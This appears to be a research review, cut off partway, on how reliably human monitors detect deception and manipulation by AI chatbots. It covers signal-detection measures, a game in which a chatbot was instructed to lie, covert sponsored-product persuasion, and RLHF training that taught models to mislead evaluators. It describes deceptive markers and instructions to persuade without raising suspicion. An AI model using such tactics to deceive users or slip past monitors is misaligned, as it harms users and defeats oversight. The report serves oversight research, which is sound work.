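# How reliably people detect manipulation by AI systems, and how fatigue, rotation and screening change it

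## What a human monitor does and how detection is measured

Human oversight of artificial intelligence means assigning people to watch what an AI system writes or does and step in when something goes wrong. Regulators rely on it heavily. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, for instance, requires that people oversee high-risk systems. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) divides the job into monitoring (observing the system's behaviour against a benchmark) and intervening (correcting an output, halting a process or passing the case to someone else). In this report, a monitor is a person whose task is to watch an AI system and object when something is wrong.

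Much of the research on oversight concerns ordinary errors, such as a misread medical scan. Deception and manipulation are harder to monitor for, because the output under review may itself make the monitor less suspicious. Most experiments that expose people to deceptive or manipulative AI systems date from 2025 and 2026. The measures used to score people's performance come from the psychology of perception and are decades older.

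### Deception, persuasion and manipulation

Suppose a shopper asks a chatbot which laptop to buy. Deception is causing someone to hold a false belief through lies, omission or misleading truths. The chatbot could deceive the shopper by quoting the manufacturer's twelve-hour battery figure and leaving out the independent tests that found six. Persuasion is changing what someone believes or does through communication, openly or covertly. The chatbot could persuade the shopper by arguing for the cheaper laptop and giving its reasons. Manipulation is influence that works by hiding its aim or exploiting a weakness in the person's reasoning or feelings. If the chatbot had an undisclosed instruction to sell one brand, it could manipulate the shopper by flattering their taste and pressing them to decide before they had time to compare laptops.

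The battery answer contains no false sentence, and that kind of deception is hard to catch. *DECOR* (Cai, Yeh and colleagues, 2026) uses research on human communication to identify four ways a response can mislead. The response can omit or bury a fact, distort or invent one, shift to another subject, or blur the meaning with hedges and jargon. In one of the paper's cases, a model promotes a college that has low enrolment and no elite partnerships. The text doesn't mention the lack of partnerships, and it discusses mentorship instead of enrolment. A reader who has only the promotional text has very little evidence that it is misleading.

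Researchers disagree about whether manipulation has to be hidden. Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, define it as an AI system covertly steering a user toward an objective that the user cannot see. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) acknowledges "hidden influence" as the field's most influential view of manipulation, but treats covertness as a good proxy rather than a defining feature. On this view, relying on covertness backfires in some cases.

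A shopping experiment offers a plausible case of that sort. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had frequent e-book readers choose a book from a real catalogue in which one in five products, picked at random, was sponsored. In one condition, the researchers warned participants that the chatbot would promote certain products and labelled those products "Sponsored". In that condition, 55.5% still chose a sponsored book, compared with the roughly 20% expected from random choice. Although the warning and labels disclosed the commercial aim, the chatbot would still have manipulated these readers if its techniques exploited a weakness.

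Intent is the other difficulty in defining manipulation. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) sets out four axes for a definition: incentives, intent, covertness and harm. Incentives can exist without anyone planning them. For example, a recommender system may have an incentive to make its users more predictable, since predictable users are easier to keep engaged. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* deliberately uses a minimal definition of intent, in which a system intends a behaviour if observers can understand it as reasoning or planning about how that behaviour affects some objective. This excludes accidental behaviour without requiring the system to have a humanlike mind.

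A monitor reading a transcript can rarely establish whether a model knowingly chose to deceive. Cai and colleagues point out that there is no settled way to measure this from the outside, so they audit what happened to the facts. Human monitors usually have only the same evidence, which is a good practical reason to define deception by its effect on belief.

### Where the monitor stands

A monitor can talk with the system, read its conversations with other people, or approve its actions before they take effect. One person can do more than one of these. Gaube and colleagues give the example of a radiologist who uses a diagnostic system, overrides its mistakes and reports the pattern to others.

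The person talking with the system is also its target, and may not notice the manipulation. In *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026), 150 people planned a trip to Paris and researched a work presentation with a chatbot. Ten of the chatbot's 28 turns followed a script for a "dark pattern", a tactic that steers people against their own interests. The tactics included flattery, a lopsided description of two hotels and a first-person claim to remember the smell of bread. Participants could flag any message, but 120 of the 150 flagged none of the scripted turns.

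Participants missed manipulation partly because they had a trip to plan, but also because the text they were judging influenced their judgement. They flagged only 4% of the flattering turns and accepted the accompanying suggestion 77% of the time. Participants who trusted AI more followed the chatbot more often and reported less awareness of manipulation, but the researchers measured trust after the conversations, so the chatbot may have produced some of that trust.

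The two lead authors, reading from outside the conversation, detected far more than the participants did. They judged a random sample of 150 turns without seeing the script, and each found a dark pattern in 45 of the 51 scripted turns and flagged 2 of the 99 neutral ones. They also had a codebook, a professional interest in the subject and no competing task, so the whole gap should not be credited to their outside position. Definitions alone do not seem to explain it either. Two groups of participants read a briefing on the five tactics beforehand and still flagged only about 10% of the scripted turns on average, against 3.7% in the control group, a difference that could be due to chance.

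An approver sees a proposed action, such as a command to run or a payment to send, and permits or refuses it. This work can be fast and repetitive. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) ran workshops on a similar task in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*. Subject experts had 20 minutes to check the points that an AI system had awarded to 82 student answers, which left under 15 seconds for each. Many participants tried to check every answer anyway and found this approach ineffective and frustrating.

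Faas and colleagues also cite four conditions for an effective overseer from earlier work by Sterz and colleagues: the power to change the outcome, enough knowledge to see that it needs changing, control over one's own conduct (which fatigue undermines), and the motivation to do the job properly. Monitors in different positions tend to fall short on different conditions. A chatbot user can close the window but may not know there is a reason to. Someone who reads the transcript the next day may see the problem clearly but too late to help that user. An approver can refuse an action but may have only a one-line description of what it would do.

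### Noticing, identifying and not complying

Studies of manipulation often report a single number, but people can notice that something is wrong, identify what it is, and resist being steered, and these are separate outcomes. Salvi and colleagues measured all three. When they instructed a chatbot to push sponsored books without disclosing it, 61.2% of participants chose one, compared with 22.4% of those who used an ordinary search page with sponsored books ranked near the top. Only 22.3% of the chatbot's users reported any bias. Of the products those users named as promoted, 80.1% were sponsored.

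The study's main detection figure is 17.9%, which includes a score of zero for everyone who noticed nothing. The figure is low mainly because most people never suspected anything. The minority who did were usually right about which products the chatbot was pushing.

The outcomes come apart in other ways too. One participant in the interviews that Smith and colleagues ran while designing their warning interface had "the feeling that it was trying to push me, but I didn't know how". That is noticing without identifying. In the experiment by Poonsiriwong and colleagues, one type of warning reduced compliance from 71.7% to 53.7% with no measurable rise in flagging, so people can resist more without visibly detecting more. The chatbot's claims to human experience drew the most flags of any tactic, 14%, and participants still went along with 73.3% of the suggestions attached to them. (These are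 averages over everyone, so they do not show that the same people flagged and then complied.)

Research on phishing e-mails faces the same problem. *Quantifying Phishing Susceptibility for Detection and Behavior Decisions* (Canfield et al., 2016) compared deciding whether a message was phishing with deciding what to do about it, and found that performance differed between the two tasks. Participants behaved cautiously but were still vulnerable because they had limited ability to tell the messages apart. The phishing detection rates have no obvious bearing on chatbots, but the need to measure detection separately from behavior applies to both. A person may decline a hotel that a chatbot recommends because it costs too much, and a study that counts only choices would record this as resisting manipulation.

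The most important outcome depends on the monitor's role. A user who ignores a manipulative suggestion is safe for the moment, even if they don't notice the manipulation, but nobody else learns that the system produced it. Someone who reads other people's conversations can protect them only by noticing the manipulation and objecting.

### Hit rate, false-alarm rate, discrimination and criterion

The hit rate is the share of real cases of manipulation that the monitor flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless cases they flag. A hit rate means little without the false-alarm rate, since a monitor can reach 100% by flagging everything.

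Signal detection theory separates a monitor's ability to detect manipulation from their readiness to flag it. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, describe a quantity that varies from case to case, which for a monitor can be thought of as suspicion. Manipulative cases arouse more suspicion on average than harmless ones, but suspicion varies within each group, so their bell curves overlap. The monitor flags any case that exceeds a threshold, called the criterion. Lowering the criterion increases both hits and false alarms. To get more hits with fewer false alarms, the monitor has to get better at telling the cases apart, which means less overlap between the curves.

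With H for the hit rate and F for the false-alarm rate, two formulas recover ability and readiness:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

The function z turns a proportion into a position on a standard bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. Half of the curve lies below the middle, so z(0.50) is 0. About 84% lies below the point one standard deviation above it, so z(0.84) is about 1, and z(0.05) is about −1.64. Discrimination, d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the peaks of the two curves, and a value of 0 means the monitor cannot tell real cases from harmless ones. The value c is the position of the criterion, which is positive for a monitor who is reluctant to flag and negative for one who flags readily.

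Stanislaw and Todorov work through an observer with a hit rate of 93.32% and a false-alarm rate of 30.85%. The z values are 1.5 and −0.5, so d′ is 2.0 and c is −0.5. A second observer with the same d′ but a c of +0.5 would have a hit rate of about 69% and a false-alarm rate of about 7%. The two are equally good at telling cases apart, although the second looks much worse if they are ranked by hit rate alone.

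Which remedy makes sense depends on this distinction. Jury research cited by Stanislaw and Todorov found that instructions about reasonable doubt changed jurors' willingness to convict but not their ability to tell guilty from innocent defendants. In radiology, doctors disagreed about the same X-ray partly because they used different criteria. After this was discovered, radiologists learned to go through all the images with a low criterion first, then re-examine the positives with a high one.

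*Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies the same framework to people who oversee AI. In the chatbot experiment, the outside readers each had 45 hits out of 51 and 2 false alarms out of 99. This gives each a d′ of about 3.2 and a c of about +0.4, which indicates excellent discrimination and a slight reluctance to flag. The same measures cannot be calculated from the participants' flagging rate, because it covers only the scripted turns and there is no matching false-alarm rate. Many participants also flagged nothing, and d′ could not be computed for them in any case because z(0) is minus infinity.

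The d′ formula assumes that both curves are normal and equally wide, and researchers need graded ratings of suspicion, not yes-or-no answers, to check this. Langer and colleagues note that measuring the detection of unfairness requires first choosing a standard of fairness. Measuring the detection of manipulation poses the same problem, given the disputes over concealment and intent. Even the two expert readers, using the same codebook, disagreed on about 9% of turns.

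### When real cases are rare

Prevalence is the share of reviewed cases that actually involve manipulation. It is usually high in experiments. In one experiment, about a third of the chatbot's turns followed a manipulative script. Prevalence may be far lower in deployment, which would make each flag less likely to be correct at the same detection and false-alarm rates.

Take an invented monitor who reviews 10,000 exchanges, of which 10 are manipulative. The hit rate is 60% and the false-alarm rate is 5%.

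| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulative | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| Harmless | about 500 | about 9,490 | 9,990 |

The monitor catches 6 manipulative exchanges and raises about 500 false alarms, so about 1 flag in 84 is correct. The monitor is still competent, with a d′ of about 1.9. Overall accuracy is about 95%, but a monitor who never flags anything would score 99.9%.

A stricter criterion reduces false alarms but increases misses. If the same monitor, with d′ unchanged, adopted a criterion strict enough to cut the false-alarm rate to 0.1%, there would be only about 10 false alarms. The hit rate would drop to about 12%, so the monitor would catch roughly 1 of the 10 manipulative exchanges. This calculation also assumes that the rarity of manipulation doesn't affect the monitor's behaviour, although people tend to miss more when what they are looking for is rare.

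Better discrimination helps, but most flags would still be wrong. In the sample they read, each of the two expert readers made 47 flags, and 45 were right. At the same hit and false-alarm rates on the 10,000 exchanges, each would catch about 9 of the 10 manipulative ones but also flag about 200 harmless ones, so about 1 flag in 24 would be right.

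## Telling whether an AI system is lying

### How well people catch human lies

Psychologists had studied how well people detect each other's lies for decades before anyone ran a similar experiment with chatbots. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined results from 206 documents and 24,483 judges. In a typical study, 41 people judged 16 statements of about a minute each, half of them lies, with no evidence except the speaker's words and manner. On average, the judges were right 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They recognised 61% of the truths but only 47% of the lies.

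Changing the conditions made little difference. Judges did slightly better if they had already seen the speaker (56% against 52%) or if the liar had no time to prepare. They did worst with silent video, when they did little better than guessing. Judges who had only a written transcript did about as well as those who could hear the speaker, so the lack of a voice and face may not make a chatbot's lies harder to catch.

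The average d′ across these studies was 0.24, which means people were very poor at telling lies from truths. In studies where people caught more of the lies, they also tended to disbelieve more of the truths. Bond and DePaulo conclude that the studies differed mainly in how suspicious the judges were, and much less in how well they could tell lies from truths.

The best-known explanation for the gap between truths and lies is communication researcher Timothy Levine's truth-default theory, which holds that people believe what others tell them unless something makes them suspicious. In *When to believe lies*, an essay for the Institute of Art and Ideas, Levine observes that most readers won't have wondered whether he really wrote the book he mentions until he raises the question. Believing others by default usually serves people well, because most communication is honest.

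A judge with this habit will look more accurate when lies are rare. Levine calculates overall accuracy by weighting the accuracy for truths and the accuracy for lies by the share of each. If 5% of statements were lies, Bond and DePaulo's averages would give an overall accuracy of about 60%, although the judges would still miss more than half of the lies. Experimenters usually present equal numbers of truths and lies, which hides this effect.

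Bond and DePaulo explain this differently, arguing that people picture a liar as anxious and ashamed, rarely meet anyone who fits the picture, and are reluctant to call someone a liar. That reluctance might be weaker with a chatbot, since people don't have to worry about insulting it. The truth default seems more likely to carry over, because it only requires that nothing prompts people to consider whether they are being lied to. In the trip-planning experiment by Poonsiriwong and colleagues, most participants flagged none of the manipulative turns, which fits the theory, though they were also busy with other tasks.

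### Questioning two chatbots when one may lie

The most direct test with AI systems is a detective game that Candussio, Ballarin and colleagues ran for three days at an Italian-language science festival (*RogueAI*, 2026). Each player read a short case file and questioned two chatbots, both running OpenAI's GPT-4.1. In one case, somebody had sent an insulting e-mail from the festival's official account. The researchers told one chatbot that it was innocent and must answer truthfully, and told the other that it had sent the e-mail and could lie about it. The player could ask each chatbot up to four questions and then had to choose one to shut down.

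The deceptive chatbot could tell the truth whenever that was more convincing, so players had to look for a pattern across its answers. This differs from the riddle about two guards and two doors, where one guard always lies and the other always tells the truth, so asking either what the other would say reveals the safe door. A few players tried a version of the riddle's question anyway and did no better than the others.

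Players finished 415 games and picked the deceptive chatbot in 235 of them, or 56.6%. If the games are independent, the 95% confidence interval is about 52% to 61%, so the players probably did slightly better than guessing. They scored 59.9% on the e-mail case, 55.4% on a case about stolen bank credentials, and 46.7% on a case in which a villain impersonated a superhero. Differences of this size between the cases could easily be due to chance, though the impersonation may have been harder to detect.

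Players who used all eight questions were right 56.4% of the time, almost exactly the overall average. This is limited evidence against long interrogations, because players decided when to stop. Those who spotted a contradiction could stop after three questions, so the players who used all eight may have been the ones who were still unsure. An experiment would have to assign the number of questions at random to test whether extra questions help.

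In 37% of games the player accused a chatbot directly, for example by telling it that it was lying. Players were right in 50.6% of those games and in 60.2% of the others. Candussio and colleagues suggest that these players had already settled on a suspect and were giving it a chance to deny the accusation convincingly. The paper reports no significance test for this comparison, but a rough calculation from its figures suggests that a gap this large would arise by chance about 6% of the time. Players who were struggling may also have been more likely to make accusations, in which case the accusations didn't cause the lower accuracy.

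Tactics that sound sensible did no better. In most games, players asked both chatbots many of the same questions, but this had no clear relation to success. Players who asked about specific facts, such as timestamps or access logs, were right 52.8% of the time, compared with 59.5% for those who didn't. Both chatbots knew the shared facts of the case, and players had no independent record to check the answers against.

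### The signs that players missed

The deceptive chatbot asked the detective more questions, hedged more often with words such as "perhaps" and "probably", and wrote slightly shorter answers.

| Average per answer | Truthful chatbot | Deceptive chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Question marks | 0.12 | 0.36 |
| Share of answers with a hedge | 16.6% | 29.8% |
| Words | 75.1 | 70.7 |
| Ellipses | 0.004 | 0.024 |

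The difference in ellipses could be due to chance. Candussio and colleagues trained a simple statistical classifier on the differences between the two chatbots on these four markers. On games left out of its training, it picked the deceptive chatbot 75.6% of the time. Questions back to the player were its most useful clue, followed by hedges. A cruder rule, which picks whichever chatbot used fewer words, was right 60.8% of the time. It got about 17 more games right than the players did, a difference that could be due to chance.

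The classifier's score shows that the conversations contained useful evidence, but not that festival visitors should have known what to look for. The classifier learned from hundreds of games labelled with the answers, whereas players learned the answer only after making a choice. The players concentrated on whether the alibis made sense, which is a reasonable way to investigate a crime. Candussio and colleagues didn't test whether telling players to watch for hedges and deflection would have made them as accurate as the classifier.

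Some of the signs may also have come from the chatbots' instructions. In the e-mail case, the researchers told the deceptive chatbot to "divert without giving a direct answer" if the detective asked how it sent the message, and answering with a question is an obvious way to do that. They told the truthful chatbot to explain anything it left out, which tends to make answers longer. A different model, or the same model with different instructions, might lie in long, confident paragraphs, and a monitor who had learned to distrust hedging would then do worse than before.

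Research on human lies gives another reason not to generalise from one classifier. Miah, Anika and colleagues (2025), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, gave GPT-4o a few labelled examples and asked it to identify lies. It was right about 80% of the time on courtroom testimony and 75% on hotel reviews, but only 56% on people's descriptions of someone they liked or disliked.

People using an accurate lie-detection model may still judge deception less accurately than the model does alone. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025), the model scored 0.90 alone, while participants who saw its predictions scored 0.76. These scores can be read as the chance of ranking a random lie as more suspicious than a random truth. Participants used the model's advice, but they also overruled it when it was right.

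### Converting the scores to d′

The players' 56.6% looks slightly better than the 54% for human lies, but the tasks are different. Choosing which of two speakers is lying is easier than judging one speaker alone, because the judge can compare them. For a choice between two, the standard conversion is:

d′ = √2 × z(proportion correct)

The √2 appears because the judge relies on the difference between two levels of suspicion. The levels vary independently, so their difference has a standard deviation √2 times that of either level.

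For the players, z(0.566) is about 0.17, which gives a d′ of about 0.24. For the classifier, z(0.756) is about 0.69, which gives a d′ of about 0.98. The rule about fewer words has a d′ of about 0.39. These figures assume normal curves of equal width and that players did not favor the chatbot on the left or the right.

The players' d′ matches the average for human lies to two decimal places. The match is partly a coincidence, because the people and the lies were so different, but the festival results give no reason to think people are better at catching chatbots' lies than each other's. Bond and DePaulo calculate that a judge with a d′ of 0.24 who sees one statement at a time can be right at most about 55% of the time when half the statements are lies. Under the same conditions, a judge with the classifier's d′ could be right at most about 69% of the time.

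### When there may be no liar

RogueAI players knew from the start that exactly one of the two chatbots had permission to deceive, so they didn't have to decide whether to be suspicious. Most monitors get no such warning. They may read honest answers for weeks, and they have to notice that something is wrong before they can identify the problem. If truth-default theory is right, they will miss many lies because they never consider that an answer might be false.

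Players also didn't need to set a threshold for suspicion, because the forced choice made them accuse one of the chatbots. They couldn't miss a lie through caution and wouldn't be penalized for being too suspicious in general. A monitor who can let every answer through does have to set a threshold. If the monitor can tolerate false alarms on 5% of honest answers, they would catch only about 8% of the lies with a d′ of 0.24, and about 25% with the classifier's d′ of 0.98.

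A monitor will also rarely have an honest copy of the suspect system answering the same questions. But real monitors may have evidence that the players lacked. Bond and DePaulo note that when people describe how they discovered a lie, they seldom mention the liar's behaviour at the time. They usually found out days, weeks or months later, from physical evidence or from someone else. A monitor could similarly check an AI system's account against logs, files or a second source. RogueAI measures how well people judge honesty from conversation alone, so its results have little bearing on monitors who can check the claims.

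The sample and setup also limit the result. The players were festival visitors of various ages whose experience with chatbots is unknown, the crimes were fictional, and there was no penalty for a wrong verdict. All the games used a single 2025 model, GPT-4.1. Newer models might deceive more skilfully or leave different traces, which the experiment didn't test. It is a useful pilot, but not a good estimate of how often a trained monitor would catch a current system in a lie.

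### Asking the questions or reading the transcript

Someone who questions a system can follow up on a suspicious answer, which a person reading the transcript later cannot do. The clearest evidence that this matters for AI comes from a study of whether people can tell humans from machines, rather than whether they can detect lies. *GPT-4 is judged more human than humans* (Rathi, Taylor and colleagues, 2024) used conversations from a Turing test, in which a person questions an unseen partner and decides whether it is a human or a machine. The original questioners were right 64.8% of the time. When 109 students read a sample of 500 of those conversations, they were right 48.6% of the time.

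The readers judged the most convincing version of GPT-4 to be human 78% of the time, compared with 58.2% for actual people. They correctly identified ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, as a machine 85% of the time. Rathi and colleagues take this as a sign that losing the chance to ask questions hurts detection most when the machine is convincing. They also note that the questioners came from social media while the readers were undergraduates earning course credit, so part of the gap between the two groups may reflect who took part.

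Readers were less accurate on longer transcripts, which may be another effect of letting questioners choose when to stop. Those who were confident could end the conversation early, so the short transcripts probably contained the clearest giveaways.

Newer studies confirm that people can struggle with this task, though results depend on the setting. In *Inverse Turing Bench* (2026), several language models and GPTZero, a program that detects machine-written text, beat human judges, whose accuracy fell below chance when the AI system had a carefully written persona. Humans did better than AI models with spoken conversations in *Human or Machine* (2026), where human judges were right 72.8% of the time and nine AI models averaged 45.3%.

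None of this measures honesty, because whether a chatbot passes for a person doesn't determine whether it lies about other things, such as an e-mail. Studies of human lies address the difference between questioners and readers more directly, and they don't show the same pattern. In experiments that compared people talking with the liar to people only observing, Bond and DePaulo found no significant difference in how well the two groups told lies from truths, though the people in the conversation were more inclined to believe their partner.

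How reliably people detect manipulation by AI systems probably depends on what they are looking for. Two expert readers caught most of the scripted manipulation in the trip-planning transcripts, but flattery is visible in the text, while a lie such as a false alibi can be spotted only if it contradicts something else in the transcript or something the reader already knows. Giving the RogueAI transcripts to a new group of readers would test this fairly cheaply.

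### Wrong answers that look right

An AI system can give people false beliefs without intending to. Levine (2014) counts a message as deceptive only if it involves some intent, awareness or purpose to mislead, so an answer that is merely wrong is honest under his definition. Training may still make wrong answers of this kind more convincing.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) set out to show that reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) can teach a model to mislead people. RLHF trains a model to produce answers that people rate highly, usually by using a second model, called a reward model, that imitates the human ratings. If people sometimes approve wrong answers because they sound good, the training can reward the model for sounding good.

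The researchers compared small language models before and after this training. In one task, 35 evaluators read the model's argument for one of two answers to a question about a long passage, and had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. In the other, 10 students with programming experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked and could run it on their own test cases. The evaluators earned more when they were right.

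After the models were trained, people approved their output more often, but the output was hardly any more accurate. The table shows how often evaluators accepted wrong answers, which would count as misses for a monitor. Wen and colleagues trained the question-answering model once with a reward model built for that task and once with a general one based on users' preferences between chatbots.

| Task | Wrong answers accepted before training | After training |
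|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 29.6% | 47.9% |

With the task-specific reward, the evaluators' overall error rate rose from 42.9% to 58.5%, which is worse than random guessing. The trained model cherry-picked or invented evidence from the passage and built consistent arguments around it. On the programming task, evaluators typically wrote two or three simple tests, and the trained model learned to produce faulty programs that passed them. Its code was also harder to read and contained fewer of the mistakes that people usually check for.

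The three-minute limit matters a great deal because the passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or very roughly 3,700 words, which most people would need around a quarter of an hour to read. The evaluators therefore had to rely on the model's argument and whatever they could find by skimming. Several people with unlimited time had originally established the correct answers.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) seriously challenge the study in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They examined its code and found that the training had cut the passages so short that about 86–88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model wasn't given the passage at all. The model being trained could rarely work out the right answer, and the reward model couldn't recognise one, so the model mainly learned to be persuasive.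 Wen and colleagues told them that limited information was part of the design, but the original paper doesn't mention it.

Chandna and colleagues then repeated the general-reward version with full passages, a newer model and step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. They attribute the original result to the missing text, but the choice of model or the added reasoning must have mattered too. When they removed the text again and kept the newer model, accuracy stayed near chance, but the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy didn't return.

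The criticism undermines the claim that ordinary training makes models this misleading. It weakens the findings about the evaluators less, because hurried people with the passage in front of them still accepted most of the trained question-answering models' wrong answers, whatever caused the models to argue as they did. Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for human approval can create incentives to mislead. They didn't repeat the human evaluation, so it is unclear whether people would catch their more accurate model's errors more easily.

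## Noticing that an AI system is steering a choice or belief

A chatbot can steer people with accurate statements that favour one option, so someone who asks it to recommend a book or explain a news story may have no lie to catch, unlike the players in the detective game. In several experiments, researchers set up an AI system to favour one side without telling participants. Most of these experiments measured changes in participants' choices or beliefs much more carefully than whether participants noticed the steering.

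### A chatbot that promotes certain books

The most detailed figures on noticing come from the shopping study by Salvi and colleagues, two preregistered experiments run in January and February 2026. The 2,012 participants, all in the United States, browsed a catalogue of 5,495 Kindle titles and chose one to receive afterwards. Because software picked the sponsored fifth of the books at random, those books were no better on average than the others. (The researchers later found that they couldn't deliver the books and paid out the price in cash, but nobody knew this during the experiments.)

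One group used an ordinary search page with sponsored books at the top. The other four groups talked with a chatbot running on one of five models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. The neutral version listed the sponsored book first but gave every book its ordinary catalogue description. The persuading version had instructions to push sponsored books strongly and never reveal this. A third version pushed just as hard, but participants read a warning beforehand and saw "Sponsored" labels. The fourth had instructions to persuade subtly enough to avoid suspicion.

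| Condition | Chose a sponsored book | Reported noticing bias | Share of named books that were sponsored | Detection score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search page | 22.4% | 11.7% | 24.4% | 2.9% |
| Neutral chatbot | 26.8% | 10.7% | 37.6% | 3.6% |
| Persuading chatbot | 61.2% | 22.3% | 80.1% | 17.9% |
| Persuading, with warning and labels | 55.5% | 39.9% | 87.3% | 35.1% |
| Persuading, with instructions to hide it | 40.7% | 14.6% | 68.0% | 9.5% |

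The neutral chatbot did not sell significantly more sponsored books than the search page, so talking to a chatbot was not enough to change people's choices. Instructing the chatbot to persuade people increased sales of sponsored books about equally with all five models.

Of the people who used the persuading chatbot, 61.2% chose a sponsored book and only 22.3% reported bias, so at least 38.9% chose a sponsored book without reporting bias. Some of them would have picked the same book anyway. Persuasion raised the share choosing sponsored books by about 34 percentage points compared with the neutral chatbot.

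The subtle chatbot, which hid its persuasion, raised the share by only about 14 points over the neutral one, less than half the effect of open pushing. But fewer people noticed bias than with open pushing, and the proportion who did was not significantly different from the neutral chatbot's. A sponsor concerned about complaints might therefore prefer the subtle chatbot.

### How the detection score works

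After choosing a book, participants answered a yes-or-no question about whether they had noticed any bias in the recommendations. Those who said yes then saw every book the system had recommended to them and picked the ones it seemed to favour. The detection score is the share of those picks that were sponsored, and anyone who said no scored zero. For the persuading chatbot, multiplying the share who noticed bias by the accuracy of their picks gives the reported 17.9%.

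Missing a sponsored book doesn't lower the score. Someone who saw four sponsored books and named only one of them would score 100%, while someone who named two books, one of them sponsored, would score 50%. The score measures how often people formed a correct suspicion, but it is a poor measure of how much of the promotion they caught.

A low noticing rate could mean that people couldn't tell the difference or that they were reluctant to call anything biased. The neutral chatbot helps separate these explanations, because 10.7% of its users also reported bias. Treating that as the false-alarm rate gives a d′ of about 0.48 for the persuading chatbot and 0.19 for the subtle one. The criterion for the persuading chatbot is about +1.0, so people were also very reluctant to report bias. These figures are rough. The neutral chatbot did put sponsored books first, so some of its users who reported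 bias were right, and the true d′ may be somewhat higher.

People who suspected the persuading chatbot were usually right about the books, so a monitor who is already suspicious may do much better than participants did overall. But the people who noticed were a self-selected group. They may have read more carefully or had a chatbot that oversold more crudely, so their accuracy doesn't show how everyone else would do if prompted to look for bias.

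### The "Sponsored" label

When the screen showed a warning and labels, the share of participants choosing a sponsored book was 5.7 percentage points lower. The difference was not statistically significant, but its confidence interval runs from a 15-point drop to a 4-point rise, so the warning and labels may have had a moderate effect that the study was too small to confirm. The comparison is also slightly weaker because the labelled and unlabelled versions came from separate experiments about two weeks apart.

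More surprisingly, 60% of the people in the labelled condition reported no bias. Salvi and colleagues suggest that people noticed the labels but did not apply them to the chatbot's arguments. Participants may also have understood the question differently, since a shopper who has been told that a chatbot will promote certain books may not call it "bias" when it does. The 35.1% detection score therefore does not cleanly measure how many people understood what the chatbot was doing.

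The debriefing results give some support to the researchers' explanation. Participants chose between keeping their book and taking one dollar, then chose again after learning which books were sponsored and what the experiment was about. The share keeping the book fell by 5.0 percentage points in the labelled condition and 5.2 in the unlabelled one. If the labels had already made the persuasion clear, the drop should have been smaller in the labelled condition. But the debriefing also described the experiment as a study of manipulation, which may have led some people to give up their book regardless of what they already knew.

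Before the debriefing, between 30% and 39% of people in each condition kept their book rather than take a dollar, and the differences between conditions were not significant. The researchers conclude that persuasion produced real conviction, because people exposed to it valued their choice as much as anyone else. That may be right, but most people preferred the dollar even though the books cost $7.40 on average, so few of them can have cared much about the choice. People might look harder for bias when buying a car or a pension.

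In an earlier experiment, people also struggled to spot advertisements in the answers of a more general chatbot. Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *GenAI Advertising*, gave 179 people a chatbot with no advertisements, with labelled ones or with unlabelled ones embedded in its answers. Participants rated the answers with unlabelled advertisements more highly, but they considered the practice manipulative and intrusive once they learned about it.

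### Bad advice about money and relationships

Since the sponsored books were chosen at random, a shopper who took one usually lost little. Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, tested advice that was against the person's interests. They gave 233 people hypothetical decisions about either purchases or emotional problems such as conflicts with others. Each decision had one good option and three harmful ones. The harmful options included products that encouraged dependence, and self-blame or withdrawal in response to emotional problems.

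Participants rated the options, discussed them with an AI assistant and rated them again. One assistant tried to help, a second had a hidden aim of promoting a harmful option, and a third had the same kind of aim plus a set of established psychological tactics. In the financial decisions, people switched to a harmful option in 61.4% of cases with the second assistant, compared with 28.3% with the helpful one. (These figures are from the paper's results; its abstract gives 62.3% and 35.8%.) In the emotional decisions, the figures were 42.3% and 12.8%. The third assistant's added tactics barely changed how often people switched.

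The researchers didn't ask participants whether they suspected a hidden motive, but some mentioned it in their feedback:

| Assistant | Financial decisions | Emotional decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful | 0% | 2.5% |
| Hidden aim | 13.2% | 8.1% |
| Hidden aim and tactics | 28.9% | 9.7% |

These percentages are probably too low, because people can suspect something without volunteering it. In the financial decisions, they represent about 5 people with the second assistant and 11 with the third, so the apparent effect of the tactics could be due to chance. If it is real, the tactics made the assistant easier to suspect without making it more effective. None of the differences in the emotional decisions were statistically significant.

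Most participants still found the assistant helpful when it had a hidden aim that worked against them. In the financial decisions, 86.8% found it helpful, compared with 97.5% for the honest assistant. In the emotional decisions, the two figures were nearly equal, at 86.4% and 87.1%. User satisfaction would therefore have been little help to an operator trying to find manipulative systems, especially in the emotional decisions.

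### Manipulative wording and changed minds

A monitor might look for recognisable tactics, such as appeals to guilt or false urgency, instead of trying to judge the system's aim. Whether that would work depends partly on how closely the use of such tactics corresponds to actual influence on people. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) measured tactics and influence separately in nine studies of Google DeepMind's own model, Gemini 3 Pro, with 10,101 participants in the United Kingdom, the United States and India.

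Participants discussed a public policy, an investment or a choice between two health supplements. In one version, Gemini had instructions to argue for one side using specific manipulative tactics. In another, it had the same kind of goal but no instruction to manipulate, and was told not to invent information or deceive. A comparison group read cards that also favoured one side.

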